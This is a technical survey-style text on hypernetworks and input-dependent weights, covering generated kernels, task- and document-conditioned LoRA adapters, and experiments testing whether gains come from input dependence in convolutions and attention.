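Some generators predict all the weights of a layer or small add-on module, often just once, and the network then uses those weights for many inputs. The generator might compute them from a picture of an object to follow through a video, a sentence describing a task, or a long document.

### Why the simplest generator is far larger than the layer

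Suppose a generator takes a code of 64 numbers and outputs the 589,824 weights of a 3 × 3 kernel with 256 input and 256 output channels. If the generator is one linear layer, it needs 64 stored weights for each weight it outputs, or 37.7 million in total. This is kernel mixing with 64 candidates, since each number in the code multiplies one complete stored kernel.

Shortening the code that the generator reads doesn't solve the problem of the generator's size. The number of weights it must produce grows with the square of the layer's width, while a shorter code only divides the generator's own weight count by a constant. Bertinetto, Henriques and colleagues (2016) point out in *Learning feed-forward one-shot learners* that even for a layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs, a linear generator that reads 100 numbers needs a million weights.

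One remedy is to generate the kernel in chunks, reusing the same output weights for each chunk. Ha and colleagues did this with two linear layers. The first turns the code into a separate 64-number code for each input channel. The second, shared by all channels, turns each of these into that channel's 2,304 kernel weights. For networks with kernels of several sizes, they generated blocks of 16 × 16 channels and joined them together. One small generator produces every block, each from its own stored code.

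Bertinetto and colleagues instead factorise the layer, so that most of its weights stay static. For a linear layer,

$$y = M'\,\mathrm{diag}\big(w(z)\big)\,M\,x + b(z)$$

where $M$ and $M'$ are static matrices and the generator writes only the diagonal between them. In the convolutional version, $M$ and $M'$ are 1 × 1 convolutions, and the generator writes one small filter for each channel between them.

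A low-rank method keeps a static kernel and adds a generated correction $BA$, where $B$ is tall and narrow and $A$ is short and wide. If the example kernel is unrolled into a 256 × 2,304 matrix, a rank-8 correction requires generating 8 × (256 + 2,304) = 20,480 numbers.

The table compares these designs for the example layer. The totals include static matrices and stored codes but not biases.

| What the generator writes | Generated numbers | Stored weights (millions) |
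|---|---|---|
| Whole kernel, one linear layer | 589,824 | 37.7 |
| One slice per input channel | 589,824 | 1.20 |
| Blocks of 16 × 16 channels | 589,824 | 0.09 |
| One filter per channel between static matrices | 2,304 | 0.28 |
| Rank-8 correction to a static kernel | 20,480 | 1.90 |

Each saving restricts which kernels the generator can produce. In the second row, for example, every slice is a mixture of the same 64 stored patterns.

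### The two hypernetworks of Ha and colleagues

Ha and colleagues' image networks use the same kernels for every image, so a device can generate the kernels when it loads the network and then run it like any static network. The design reduces storage but not arithmetic. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) attributes such storage reductions to replacing separately learned layers with one shared generator.

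Ha and colleagues used a shared generator to produce the weights of 36 layers in a network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. This cut the network's parameters from 2.24 million to 0.15 million and raised its error from 5.7% to 7.2%. They suggest the error rose because layers at different depths need different kinds of filters, while a shared generator makes them more alike. A narrower static network with 0.56 million parameters had an error of 6.7%, so shrinking the network was a reasonable alternative unless storage was very tight.

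In their recurrent design, a small recurrent network reads the current input and the main network's previous state at every step and produces a short code $z_t$. Writing complete matrices from the code would multiply the memory for weights by the code's length, so the practical version only scales the rows of static matrices:

$$h_t = \phi\big(d_h(z_t)\odot W_h h_{t-1} + d_x(z_t)\odot W_x x_t + b(z_t)\big)$$

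Here $h_t$ is the main network's state, $\phi$ is its activation function, and $d_h$ and $d_x$ are lists of generated scales, one per row. This is close to FiLM, so only the hypernetworks that did not use the input generated whole kernels.

HyperLSTM applies the method to the LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what it remembers. The table shows how well HyperLSTM predicts the next character of English text, in bits per character (lower is better). Layer normalisation rescales a layer's activations using their own mean and spread.

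| Network | Parameters (millions) | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 4.25 | 1.312 |
| Wider LSTM | 6.57 | 1.306 |
| LSTM with layer normalisation | 4.26 | 1.267 |
| HyperLSTM | 4.91 | 1.265 |
| HyperLSTM with layer normalisation | 4.92 | 1.250 |

The wider LSTM's results show that extra parameters don't explain the gain. But layer normalisation, which needs no generator, gave almost the same improvement. Combining it with HyperLSTM was slightly better on this task but worse than HyperLSTM alone at generating handwriting. In an English–French translation system, replacing the LSTMs with HyperLSTMs raised the BLEU score from 38.95 to 40.03. When a HyperLSTM generated text, its weights changed most between words and very little in the middle of a word such as "reservation".

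### A network from a single example

Bertinetto and colleagues wanted a network that could recognise a new kind of object after seeing one picture of it. Their generator, the "learnet", takes this picture as input and predicts the weights of a second network, which predicts whether other pictures show the same kind of object. Each training example consists of two pictures and a label saying whether they match. The error on the second picture is passed back through the weights predicted from the first to train the generator.

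They tested this on handwritten characters, training on 30 alphabets and testing on 20 others. Given one character, the network had to find its match among 20 images, so random guessing would be wrong 95% of the time. The generator predicted the weights of only the second of three convolutions, as 64 filters of 5 × 5 weights. The table gives each design's error with the similarity measure that worked best for it.

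| Network | Error (%) |
|---|---|
| Static, same weights for both pictures | 37.3 |
| Static, separate weights for each picture | 34.6 |
| Static, separate weights, factorised | 33.6 |
| Generated weights, factorised | 28.6 |

Bertinetto and colleagues report that the error fell from 37.3% to 28.6%. The factorised static network is a closer comparison, and generating the weights lowers the error by about 5 points compared with that network.

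The same idea works for tracking an object through a video. The generator predicts weights from the object's appearance in the first frame, and the tracker uses them for the rest of the video. On a standard benchmark, this tracker lost its object 87 times, compared with 105 for the static version and 138 for a factorised static version. It ran at more than 60 frames per second. Another tracker that was continually fine-tuned during the video located objects more precisely, but it lost them 108 times and ran at only 5 frames per second.

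### Starting the generated weights at the right size

Before training, a network's weights are set to random values. He initialisation, a standard method, gives them a variance of $2/n$ in a layer where each output sums $n$ inputs, which keeps activations at roughly the same size from one ReLU layer to the next. In the example kernel, $n$ = 256 × 9 = 2,304.

The generator's output layer has 64 inputs, so this rule gives its weights a variance of 2/64. Each generated weight is a sum of 64 products. If the code's entries have a mean square of 1, that weight's variance is 64 × 2/64 = 2, which is 2,304 times too large. The generated weights are about $\sqrt{2{,}304} = 48$ times too large, and so are the layer's outputs. After three such layers, activations that started around 1 are around 110,000, which is beyond the range of the common 16-bit format, whose largest value is 65,504.

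Chang, Flokas and Lipson (2023), in *Principled Weight Initialization for Hypernetworks*, showed that the usual methods fail for this kind of reason and derived replacements by tracking the variance through both networks. For a linear generator with $m$ inputs, the corrected variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(H) = \frac{2}{m\,n\,\mathrm{E}[z^2]}$$

where $H$ stands for the generator's output weights and $z$ for an entry of the code. In the example, this makes the generator's starting weights 48 times smaller. Chang and colleagues report more stable generated weights, faster training and lower training error.

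*Hypernetworks in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a simpler fix. The generator's output layer starts with zero weights and a bias equal to an ordinary random initialisation of the main network, so the main network starts with the same sensible weights for every task. A generator that only corrects a trained network can start with a correction of zero. If the correction is a product $BA$, only one factor should start at zero, because if both do, neither receives a gradient.

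### Adapters from a task description

Fine-tuning a language model means training it further on examples of a task. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes this cheaper by freezing each trained matrix $W$ and learning only a correction:

$$W' = W + \alpha BA$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the correction's strength. If $W$ is 4,096 × 4,096 and the rank is 8, $A$ and $B$ together contain 65,536 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in $W$. The corrections for all the chosen matrices make up an adapter.

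A generator can produce the adapter without any training on the new task. *Learning to Generate Task-Specific Adapters from Task Description* (2021) generated an older kind of adapter, made of small extra layers. *From Instance Training to Instruction Learning* (2024) generated LoRA adapters from instructions and worked examples. The best-known system is *Text-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2025).

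Text-to-LoRA takes a short description of a task, which a separate network first turns into a list of numbers. According to *Don't Retrain, Remix* (2026), a study of web-browsing agents that uses Text-to-LoRA as a baseline, the generator combines these numbers with learned codes for the layer, the type of matrix and the factor ($A$ or $B$), then outputs that factor. The weights are thus generated in chunks, and software can process all the chunks as one batch.

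The three versions have 55, 34 and 5 million parameters, according to The Decoder's *New method adapts language models without training*. Most of these parameters are in the output layer, as Charakorn and colleagues note, so the generator grows with the adapter. The largest version has 55 million parameters at rank 8, 110 million at rank 16 and 219 million at rank 32.

The training data covers 479 language tasks, each with 128 alternative descriptions. Charakorn and colleagues trained the generator either to copy existing adapters or to produce adapters that help the model answer correctly. On unfamiliar tasks, training it to copy adapters gave an average accuracy of 61.8%, and training it on answers gave 66.3%.

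The next table compares methods on ten reasoning, mathematics and coding benchmarks, all using the language model Mistral-7B. The original results come from *LoRA Adapters On Tap*, except the Hyperdecoders figure, which *Zhyper* reports from the Text-to-LoRA paper. Hyperdecoders is an earlier method that generates a new adapter for every input. Abdalla, Frey and colleagues (2025) carried out the rerun in *Zhyper*.

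| Method | Original average (%) | Rerun average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 55.8 | |
| Task description in the prompt | 60.6 | |
| One static adapter for all 479 tasks | 66.3 | 65.4 |
| Hyperdecoders | 67.3 | |
| Text-to-LoRA | 67.7 | 66.4 |
| Zhyper | | 65.9 |

Generated adapters clearly outperform putting the task description in the prompt, but so does a single static adapter that doesn't use the description. Abdalla and colleagues found no statistically significant difference among Text-to-LoRA, the static adapter and their own method. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from training on many tasks, and generating the adapter adds about one point.

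Ordinary fine-tuning on the target task still works better when examples are available. On eight of the benchmarks, task-specific adapters averaged 75.8% and Text-to-LoRA 73.9%. The gap was much larger on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text. In the rerun, the task-specific adapter scored 87.9% on it, Text-to-LoRA 64.9% and the static adapter 63.4%.

A comparison with "fine-tuning" can also be a weaker test. *Learning to Predict Distributions over Weight Updates for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports that its generated adapters outperform full fine-tuning, with a larger margin at higher ranks. But the fine-tuned models were trained on the same general collection of tasks as the generator, so the adapters were compared with general-purpose models rather than models fine-tuned for each task.

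Charakorn and colleagues found that Text-to-LoRA was less accurate when the description did not match the task. In an example from The Decoder, the model answered a word problem about counting sheep correctly with adapters generated from precise descriptions and wrongly with one generated from a vague description. Accuracy also falls as a task becomes less like the training tasks.

Zhyper reduces the generator's output with the same factorisation as Bertinetto and colleagues. It stores one static $A$ and $B$ for each adapted matrix and generates only the diagonal matrix between them. At rank 8 that is eight numbers per adapted matrix, or 512 for the whole model, compared with 3.4 million for a complete adapter. Zhyper has 4.2 million parameters, of which 3.4 million are the static factors. It came within half a point of a Text-to-LoRA model 26 times its size, so a task description may need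 to control little more than a few scales.

### Adapters from a document

A language model normally answers questions about a document by reading it in the prompt, which takes memory and time for every question. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, generate an adapter that stores the document's content, so the model can answer without the text. Their main experiments use Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, and work as follows:

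1. The frozen language model reads the document, and the generator collects the activations for every token at every layer.
2. At each layer, eight learned queries use attention to draw information from the tokens. However long the text is, the result is eight lists of numbers.
3. An output layer turns each list into one row of $A$ and one column of $B$, which gives a rank-8 correction to one matrix in that layer.
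4. For a document of more than 8,000 tokens, the generator processes it in pieces and stacks the results, so the rank grows with the length.

The generator has 309 million parameters and writes about 2.4 million numbers per piece. It learns by imitation. For a document $c$ and a question $x$, training minimises

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(y \mid x, c)\;\|\;p_{\theta + H(c)}(y \mid x)\big)$$

This measures how much the answers $y$ of the adapted model, which sees only the question, differ from those of the original model with the document in its prompt. The training data contained about 3.2 million texts, mostly educational web pages, and another language model wrote ten questions for each web page. Training took about five days on eight H200 graphics cards.

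The usual way to store a document in a model's weights is to optimise a new adapter for it with the same objective, called context distillation. The table compares the methods, with scores scaled so that a model with the text in its prompt gets 100. The "ideal" version trains on the test question itself, so it serves only as an upper reference. The distillation column uses 100 generated questions per text for SQuAD and 25 for the other benchmarks, which have longer documents.

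| Benchmark | Doc-to-LoRA | Distillation | Ideal distillation | Time, Doc-to-LoRA (s) | Time, distillation (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (100 samples) | 87 | 65 | 99 | 0.09 | 631 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 86 | 75 | 90 | 0.21 | 465 |
| QASPER | 53 | 48 | 95 | 0.18 | 410 |
| MultiFieldQA | 48 | 53 | 104 | 0.20 | 431 |

Doc-to-LoRA is thousands of times faster than distillation and usually more accurate, but it loses about half of the score on two of the three long-document benchmarks. The ideal version loses almost nothing with an adapter of the same rank, so the adapter can store enough information to answer any one question, but storing enough for every possible question is harder. Doubling the rank to 16 raised the score on the full SQuAD test from 81 to 90.

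The method works on much longer texts when they are artificial. Charakorn and colleagues trained a version on texts of up to 256 tokens that each contained one four-digit number, and it recalled the number almost perfectly from texts of up to 40,000 tokens. This task requires storing only one fact, and the question is always the same. With Mistral-7B as the language model, every method of storing long documents in the weights did about as badly as providing no document.

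### Failures on unrelated questions

Charakorn and colleagues also tested questions unrelated to the stored text. They gave the generator the sentence "You are a useful assistant." and asked the model questions from SQuAD. The unmodified model, with that sentence in its prompt, scored 0.201 on an overlap measure from 0 to 1, and the model with the generated adapter scored 0.096. An adapter made by distillation didn't cause this loss. The researchers suspect that the generator learned to treat every question as being about the stored text, because every training question was. Adding unrelated questions to the training data might fix this.

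The generator worked surprisingly well on some unfamiliar inputs. When the activations came from a model that can also process images, the text-only model identified pictures from ten classes with 75% accuracy, although the generator had not been trained on any images.

Later work has extended the method to other kinds of text. According to *vSFT* (2026), researchers have used it for code repositories and for the skill files that agents read. *vSFT* itself updates an agent's weights in response to a supervisor's comments. *Internalizer* (Devine, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) reports that adapters generated from skill files have outperformed putting the same files in the prompt, so a loss of accuracy isn't inevitable. It also reports that wrong answers tend to occur when deep-layer activations drift away from those the full document would produce.

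A Doc-to-LoRA generator works with only one language model. Devine and colleagues put at least 90% of their generator's parameters in a part that different models can share, train it mostly on small models and then transfer it to DeepSeek v4 Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. The largest model in earlier work had 14 billion. On documents of up to 4,096 tokens, the adapted model predicted 84.9% of tokens correctly given the correct preceding tokens, compared with 63.4% without the adapter. This shows that the adapter stores much of the text, but the test doesn't measure how well the model answers questions.

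### One prediction per task or one per input

Generating weights once per task makes sense when many inputs share the same conditioning signal. The tracker, for example, generates weights from one picture and uses them for a whole video. A company that applies the same instructions to every request can generate an adapter once, test it before anyone uses it, and add $BA$ to $W$ so that the model runs at its normal speed.

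The benefit of generating an adapter from a document depends on how many questions will be asked about it. Doc-to-LoRA runs the document through the language model once to collect activations, which takes most of the computation needed to read it in the prompt. The adapter therefore saves little for a single question, and it usually lowers accuracy. If there are hundreds of questions about the same manual, the savings in memory and time may justify the lower accuracy.

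Predicting weights for each input is better when consecutive inputs need different treatment or nobody can describe the task in advance. *MoEGen* (2026) does this with a router that chooses compact codes for each input and a shared generator that turns them into an adapter. The model can't merge this adapter into its weights in advance, but applying it separately as $B(Ax)$ takes only 0.4% more arithmetic for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix at rank 8. Running the generator for every request takes more computation. In the Text-to-LoRA comparison, generating an adapter for each input scored 67.3% and generating one per task scored 67.7%, so per-input generation has no clear benefit when a good task description is available.

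## Checking that the gain comes from input dependence

When a dynamic convolution with four candidate kernels beats a static layer, the gain may come from the input-dependent mixing or from storing four times as many kernel weights. Researchers have tried to separate these causes by altering trained networks, training static networks of matching size, and replacing generated weights with fixed ones.

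### Swapping the mixing weights in a trained network

Chen and colleagues took a trained half-width MobileNetV2 with four kernels per layer and changed how its layers blended them, without any retraining.

| Mixing weights used | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| The generator's own | 69.4 |
| Equal weights for all four kernels | 36.0 |
| Weights generated from a different image | 27.3 |
| The generator's own, assigned to the wrong kernels | 14.8 |
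| Only the kernel with the largest weight | 0.1 |

The last result is what random guessing would give with 1,000 classes. The mixing weights are nearly equal in early layers, so keeping only one kernel there discards most of the blend.

Only swapping weights between images tests input dependence directly. If a generator returned the weights 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 for every image, making them equal or assigning them to the wrong kernels would still change the blended kernel and could ruin the network. Swapping them between images would change nothing, because every image has the same weights. Chen and colleagues use the other three changes to show that the kernels within a layer differ from one another.

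They also switched the generated weights on or off for groups of layers, with equal weights in the layers where they were off. The feature map shrinks from 112 × 112 positions in the first layers to 7 × 7 in the last.

| Layers that keep their generated weights | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 36.0 |
| 112 × 112 only | 37.9 |
| 112 × 112 to 28 × 28 | 42.5 |
| 112 × 112 to 14 × 14 | 50.9 |
| 7 × 7 only | 57.3 |
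| 14 × 14 and 7 × 7 | 67.0 |
| All | 69.4 |

The deep layers matter most, which is consistent with Yang and colleagues, who found that mixing weights hardly differ between classes in early layers. In the last layer of their network, some mixing weights also varied widely between images of the same class, so the generator's output depends on more than a predicted class.

These tests prove that the trained network relies on its generated weights, but not that a network needs them to reach the same accuracy. During training, each layer adapts to the features that earlier layers produce. Changing the mixing weights afterwards gives later layers features they were never trained on, and the statistics stored in batch normalisation no longer fit. Using another image's weights lowered accuracy by 42 points, whereas a static MobileNetV2 of the same width, trained from scratch, scored 65.4%, only four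 points below the dynamic network.

A less disruptive version of the test would replace each layer's mixing weights with their average over many images, instead of with equal weights. This would remove the input dependence but keep any differences between the kernels' average weights.

### Retraining with the same parameters or the same arithmetic

A fair comparison retrains the static network, but the result depends on which properties the two networks share. The table compares dynamic networks by Chen and colleagues with static networks that use the same amount of arithmetic or have a similar number of parameters.

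| Network | Parameters (millions) | Multiply-adds (millions) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static MobileNetV2, half width | 2.0 | 97 | 65.4 |
| Dynamic MobileNetV2, half width | 4.0 | 101 | 69.9 |
| Static MobileNetV2, full width | 3.5 | 300 | 72.0 |
| Static ResNet-10 | 5.2 | 890 | 63.5 |
| Dynamic ResNet-10 | 18.6 | 910 | 67.7 |
| Static ResNet-18 | 11.1 | 1,810 | 70.4 |

The dynamic networks score more than four points higher than static networks that use nearly the same amount of arithmetic. But static networks with fewer parameters and two or three times as much arithmetic score two to three points higher than the dynamic ones. Kernel mixing is therefore a way to use extra parameters with little extra arithmetic, but these results don't show that it is the most accurate way to use them.

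Neither comparison isolates input dependence, because the static networks also differ from the dynamic ones in size or shape. A stricter control would keep all the candidate kernels and learn one fixed set of mixing weights per layer. It would have almost as many parameters as the dynamic network during training, but each layer's kernels could be merged into one afterwards, so any advantage over an ordinary static network would have to come from easier training. Any remaining gap between this control and the dynamic network would have to come from input dependence. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues report this control.

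*LF²AR* (2025), a method for adapting language models to other kinds of data, includes a control of this kind. The method combines information from several layers of a language model, using weights computed for each input. The control uses the same pretrained model, the same added capacity and the same training budget, but the weights that combine the layers are fixed after training. It recovered part of the benefit but was consistently weaker than the input-dependent version.

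Extra storage can't fully explain the gains in other cases either. KernelWarehouse improved accuracy in networks smaller than their static counterparts, and dynamic filters improved Sieberling and colleagues' language models when model size was held equal.

### A comparison that leaves the cause open

In *Comprehensive Study Dynamic CNN*, a course project at Virginia Tech, Sherawat and Bhati (2026) compared five versions of ResNet-18. They trained each for 30 epochs with the same settings on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. The static version scored 65.2%, three versions with different attention mechanisms scored between 68.7% and 71.5%, and the version they call omni-directional convolution scored 73.4%.

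The best version also used 2.3 billion operations per image, compared with 1.5 billion for the static one. Sherawat and Bhati report no parameter counts and trained no larger static network, so the 8.2-point gain could come from input dependence, extra parameters, extra operations or any combination. The number of operations in a convolutional network grows roughly with the square of the number of channels per layer, so a static ResNet-18 with about 24% more channels in each layer would have been a suitable control.

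They credit the gain to filters that detect patterns at many orientations. But ODConv, the design they cite, has no rotated filters, so it is unclear which layer they tested.

Their experiment on time series shows that repetition doesn't solve this problem. The dynamic network was more accurate than the static one in all ten splits of the data, averaging 65.3% against 57.1%, so the difference is probably not due to chance. However, the dynamic layers started with weights from an already trained convolutional network, which may account for some of the difference.

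### Static and generated weights in image transformers

Han, Fan and colleagues (2021) ran a better-controlled comparison in *On the Connection between Local Attention and Dynamic Depth-wise Convolution*. They started from Swin Transformer, an image network that computes attention within windows of 7 × 7 positions, and replaced only the layer that combines information across positions. In one version, they removed the queries and keys and stored the attention weights as ordinary parameters, the same for every image. In others, they used 7 × 7 depthwise convolutions whose kernels were either static or generated from the input. They trained all the networks with Swin's settings.

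The table shows results for a small and a large version of each network. Parameter counts, in millions, are for the small one.

| Layer that combines positions | Parameters | ImageNet, small (%) | ImageNet, large (%) | Detection, small (mAP) | Detection, large (mAP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 28 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 50.5 | 51.9 |
| Attention with stored weights | 26 | 80.3 | 82.2 | | |
| Static convolution | 24 | 81.3 | 83.2 | 49.9 | 51.1 |
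| Convolution, one generated kernel per image | 51 | 81.9 | 83.2 | 50.5 | 51.2 |
| Convolution, one generated kernel per position | 26 | 81.8 | 83.4 | 50.8 | 51.8 |

In the first two rows, making the attention weights static lowers accuracy by about one point, but a static convolution recovers practically all of that loss with fewer parameters than either attention layer. The static attention layer stores different weights for each position in a window, whereas a convolution applies the same kernel everywhere. When Han and colleagues gave the convolution separate static weights for each position, its accuracy also fell to 80.3%. Input dependence therefore makes up for the lack of weight sharing across positions, and sharing static weights works about as well.

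Generated kernels improved the small convolutional network's ImageNet accuracy by 0.5 or 0.6 points. Extra parameters don't explain this gain, because the version that generates a kernel for each position has only 2 million more parameters than the static network and did about as well as the version with twice as many parameters. Adding squeeze-and-excitation to the static network raised its accuracy to 81.7%, so scaling whole channels brings most of the same benefit. Squeeze-and-excitation didn't help Swin, whose weights already depend on the input.

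In the large network, the gain on ImageNet nearly disappeared, but it was bigger after pretraining on 14.2 million images instead of 1.28 million. With the larger pretraining set, generating a separate kernel for each position improved the large network from 84.8% to 85.2% on ImageNet, from 52.0 to 52.9 mAP in detection, and from 50.1 to 51.3 mIoU in segmentation. Generating a single kernel per image brought no such improvement in detection or segmentation, so the benefit there seems to require weights that vary across the image.

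### Constant attention maps in trained language models

Some attention in translation models can also be replaced with fixed weights. According to *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026), Raganato and colleagues replaced all but one attention head in each encoder layer with fixed patterns in 2020 without losing translation quality. That year, You and colleagues replaced self-attention with fixed bell-shaped weights with little loss of quality, but found attention between the two languages harder to replace, which fits the results of Zhu and colleagues.

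Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, asked how much existing models use the input dependence they were trained with. They worked with BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, models that read a whole text at once and are used mainly to analyse it. For each attention head $h$, they averaged its attention maps over a set of texts $e_1, \dots, e_N$ and used the average for every input:

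$$C^h = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A^h(e_i)$$

In the altered model, each position still takes information from every other position, but in fixed proportions. Hassid and colleagues froze the model's weights and trained only a small classifier on its outputs, once for the original model and once for the altered one. Across six models and six tasks, scores fell by 8% on average. Replacing only half of the attention maps, chosen by a learned measure of how much each head depends on its input, barely lowered them.

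The next table gives the scores for one RoBERTa model, on scales where 1 is best. The last column is for a version in which every word attends only to itself, so words can't exchange information.

| Task | Original | Constant maps | No exchange between words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sentence grammatical? | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Do two sentences mean the same? | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Is the review positive? | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
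| Does one sentence follow from the other? | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Finding names | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| Labelling parts of speech | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

The average drop of 8% understates the importance of attention, because several of these tasks need little exchange between words. A better measure is the share of the difference between the last column and the original that the constant maps recover. For finding names, they recover about 90%, which makes sense if the words immediately around a name identify it. They recover only 40% for deciding whether one sentence follows from another, a task that requires matching words in two sentences, where the matching words are in different places each time.

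Many attention heads are easy to replace because their maps hardly vary with the input. In about 90% of the averaged maps, words attend mostly to themselves or their neighbours, and about 40% of heads give most of their weight to the markers that begin or separate texts.

More accurate models lost more performance when their maps became constant. The drop was also larger on the models' original training task, filling in missing words, than on other tasks. The logarithm of perplexity rose by 1 to 1.5, so perplexity roughly tripled or quadrupled. Hassid and colleagues attribute this to the models' specialisation in that task. They note that the logarithm rose by only 0.44 for ELECTRA, which was trained on a different task. But ELECTRA was much worse at filling in words to begin with, so its performance had less room to fall.

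Like the swap tests, this method alters a network that was trained with input-dependent weights, so a model trained with constant maps from the start could do better. *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (2026) switches selected heads to averaged maps earlier, while a language model is still training. For those heads, its software skips comparing positions and computing the softmax.

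### Training language models with fixed maps

In *Deconstructing Attention*, Xue, Moosavi and Aletras (2025) trained language models from scratch on 15 billion tokens. Every design had exactly the same number of parameters, about 500 million. To make attention maps that ignore the input, they computed the queries and keys from a fixed set of random vectors or from one fixed text. The model still learned how to turn these into attention maps, but after training it used the same maps for every input.

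In another design, the maps did depend on the input, but the model computed queries and keys from each word's initial representation, before any layer had added information about its context. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia articles, accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage (LAMBADA), and average accuracy on seven tests of language understanding, where random guessing scores 39.9%.

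| Attention maps | Perplexity | LAMBADA (%) | Understanding (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, in all layers | 38.1 | 22.9 | 51.9 |
| Fixed, from random vectors, in all layers | 84.8 | 1.3 | 48.0 |
| Fixed, from one text, in all layers | 79.1 | 1.4 | 50.0 |
| From words without context, in all layers | 79.9 | 3.3 | 49.4 |
| Fixed, from random vectors, in half the layers | 39.3 | 22.0 | 49.8 |
| Fixed, from one text, in half the layers | 38.5 | 20.3 | 52.6 |

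Input dependence halves perplexity, and the model can't do LAMBADA without it. Predicting the last word in LAMBADA usually requires finding something mentioned much earlier in the passage. The designs score almost the same on the understanding tests, so those tests alone would make input dependence seem unimportant.

Using fixed maps in every other layer did little harm. Xue and colleagues checked whether those layers were doing anything by removing them from the trained models, and understanding scores fell to the level of guessing. This test has the same flaw as swapping mixing weights, since the remaining layers had learned to work with the ones removed. They also trained a model with no exchange between words in half of its layers, which is a more informative comparison. Its perplexity was 45.8, so the fixed maps did contribute, but much less than the removal test suggests.

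When only the last layer kept ordinary attention and all the others used fixed maps from random vectors, perplexity stayed close to that of the ordinary model, but LAMBADA accuracy fell to zero.

### Random attention that still depends on the input

Fixing an attention map removes both its dependence on the input and the model's ability to learn what to compare. In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) separated the two. In their Frozen-QK model, the matrices that produce queries and keys keep their random starting values, but the maps still change with the input. In their MixiT model, the maps are random and the same for every input. Everything else in both models is trained.

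| Task | Ordinary transformer | Frozen-QK | MixiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval from up to 30 pairs (%) | 100 | 97.0 | 11.2 |
| Repeated look-up (%) | 100.0 | 96.7 | 48.6 |
| Adding ten-digit numbers (%) | 98.6 | 100 | 100 |
| Checking balanced brackets (%) | 95.8 | 97.4 | 96.2 |
| Sentiment of reviews (%) | 90.6 | 90.9 | 92.6 |
| Wikipedia text (log perplexity) | 2.78 | 3.07 | 3.73 |
| Educational web text (log perplexity) | 3.05 | 3.16 | 4.08 |

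In the retrieval task, the model reads a list of keys and values, then sees one of the keys again and must output its value. Models with random maps nearly solve this task when the maps depend on the input, but fail when the maps are fixed. Input dependence therefore matters far more for retrieval than learning the queries and keys. The arithmetic, bracket and sentiment tasks require neither input dependence nor learned queries and keys.

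The language results look closer than they are because the table gives the logarithm of perplexity. On Wikipedia text, perplexity was about 16 for the ordinary transformer, 22 for Frozen-QK and 42 for MixiT.

The pattern was different when the models memorised random pairs. The ordinary transformer stored 2.98 bits per trained parameter, Frozen-QK 2.25 and MixiT 2.18. Learning the queries and keys helped, but when they were frozen, input dependence added almost nothing.

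Dong and colleagues explain the retrieval results with induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and take information from the word that followed it. If a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again, the head finds "Lovelace". They observed an induction head in a trained Frozen-QK model. The mechanism could also explain why maps computed from words without context did so badly in the experiments of Xue and colleagues. The head can find "Lovelace" this way only if the key there encodes that "Ada" came before it, and the word's initial representation doesn't contain that information.

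### What the theory proves

With a fixed map, the step that combines positions is linear in its input. Suppose a list contains the pairs $(k_1, v_1)$ and $(k_2, v_2)$, and the model must return the value whose key matches the query $q$. Raising $v_1$ by 5 should raise the answer by 5 if $q = k_1$ and leave it unchanged if $q = k_2$. A linear function's output would change by the same amount in both cases, so it can't do the look-up.

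Dong and colleagues argue from the linearity of fixed attention that MixiT can't approximate every function of a sequence. They also prove that a single layer with frozen random queries and keys, followed by a feed-forward network, can approximate any continuous function in which each output depends only on the current and earlier inputs, over a bounded range of inputs. But MixiT's feed-forward layers are not linear, so for short lists of symbols, a sufficiently wide one could in principle compute the answer from a fixed mixture of all the positions. The linearity argument shows that fixed attention can't perform the look-up itself, and the 11% score shows that MixiT didn't learn another way to do it at this size.

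Jayakumar, Czarnecki and colleagues (2020), in *Multiplicative Interactions and Where to Find Them*, prove a more general result about layers that combine an input $x$ with a conditioning signal $z$. For a single output, such a layer computes

$$f(x, z) = z^\top W x + u^\top z + v^\top x + b = (W^\top z + v)^\top x + (u^\top z + b)$$

The second form is a linear layer whose weights and bias are generated from $z$. The theorem states that ReLU networks with these layers can represent strictly more functions than ReLU networks that receive $x$ and $z$ concatenated. Setting $W$ to zero gives an ordinary layer, so they can represent every function that the ordinary networks can. They can also represent the product of two numbers, which an ordinary ReLU network cannot, because it always computes a piecewise linear function. The XOR layer relies on the same kind of product.

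The theorem is about exact representation and doesn't compare networks of equal size. Ordinary networks can approximate a product as closely as needed. For example, $n$ straight segments of equal width, with their endpoints on the curve, approximate $x^2$ between 0 and 1 with an error of at most $1/(4n^2)$, so 50 segments reduce the error to 0.0001. A generated weight saves the units an ordinary network would use to form these segments, but whether that matters depends on how often the task requires products.

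Galanti and Wolf (2020), in *On the Modularity of Hypernetworks*, compare the sizes of two networks for tasks where an input $I$ determines which function of $x$ to compute. The first, $q(x, e(I))$, has static weights and receives $I$ encoded as a list of numbers $e(I)$. The second, $g(x; f(I))$, has weights generated from $I$ by a hypernetwork $f$. They prove that, for smooth target functions and under certain conditions on the encoding, $g$ can be orders of magnitude smaller than $q$. Intuitively, this is because $g$ only has to fit one function at a time, while $q$ has to fit all of them with the same weights.

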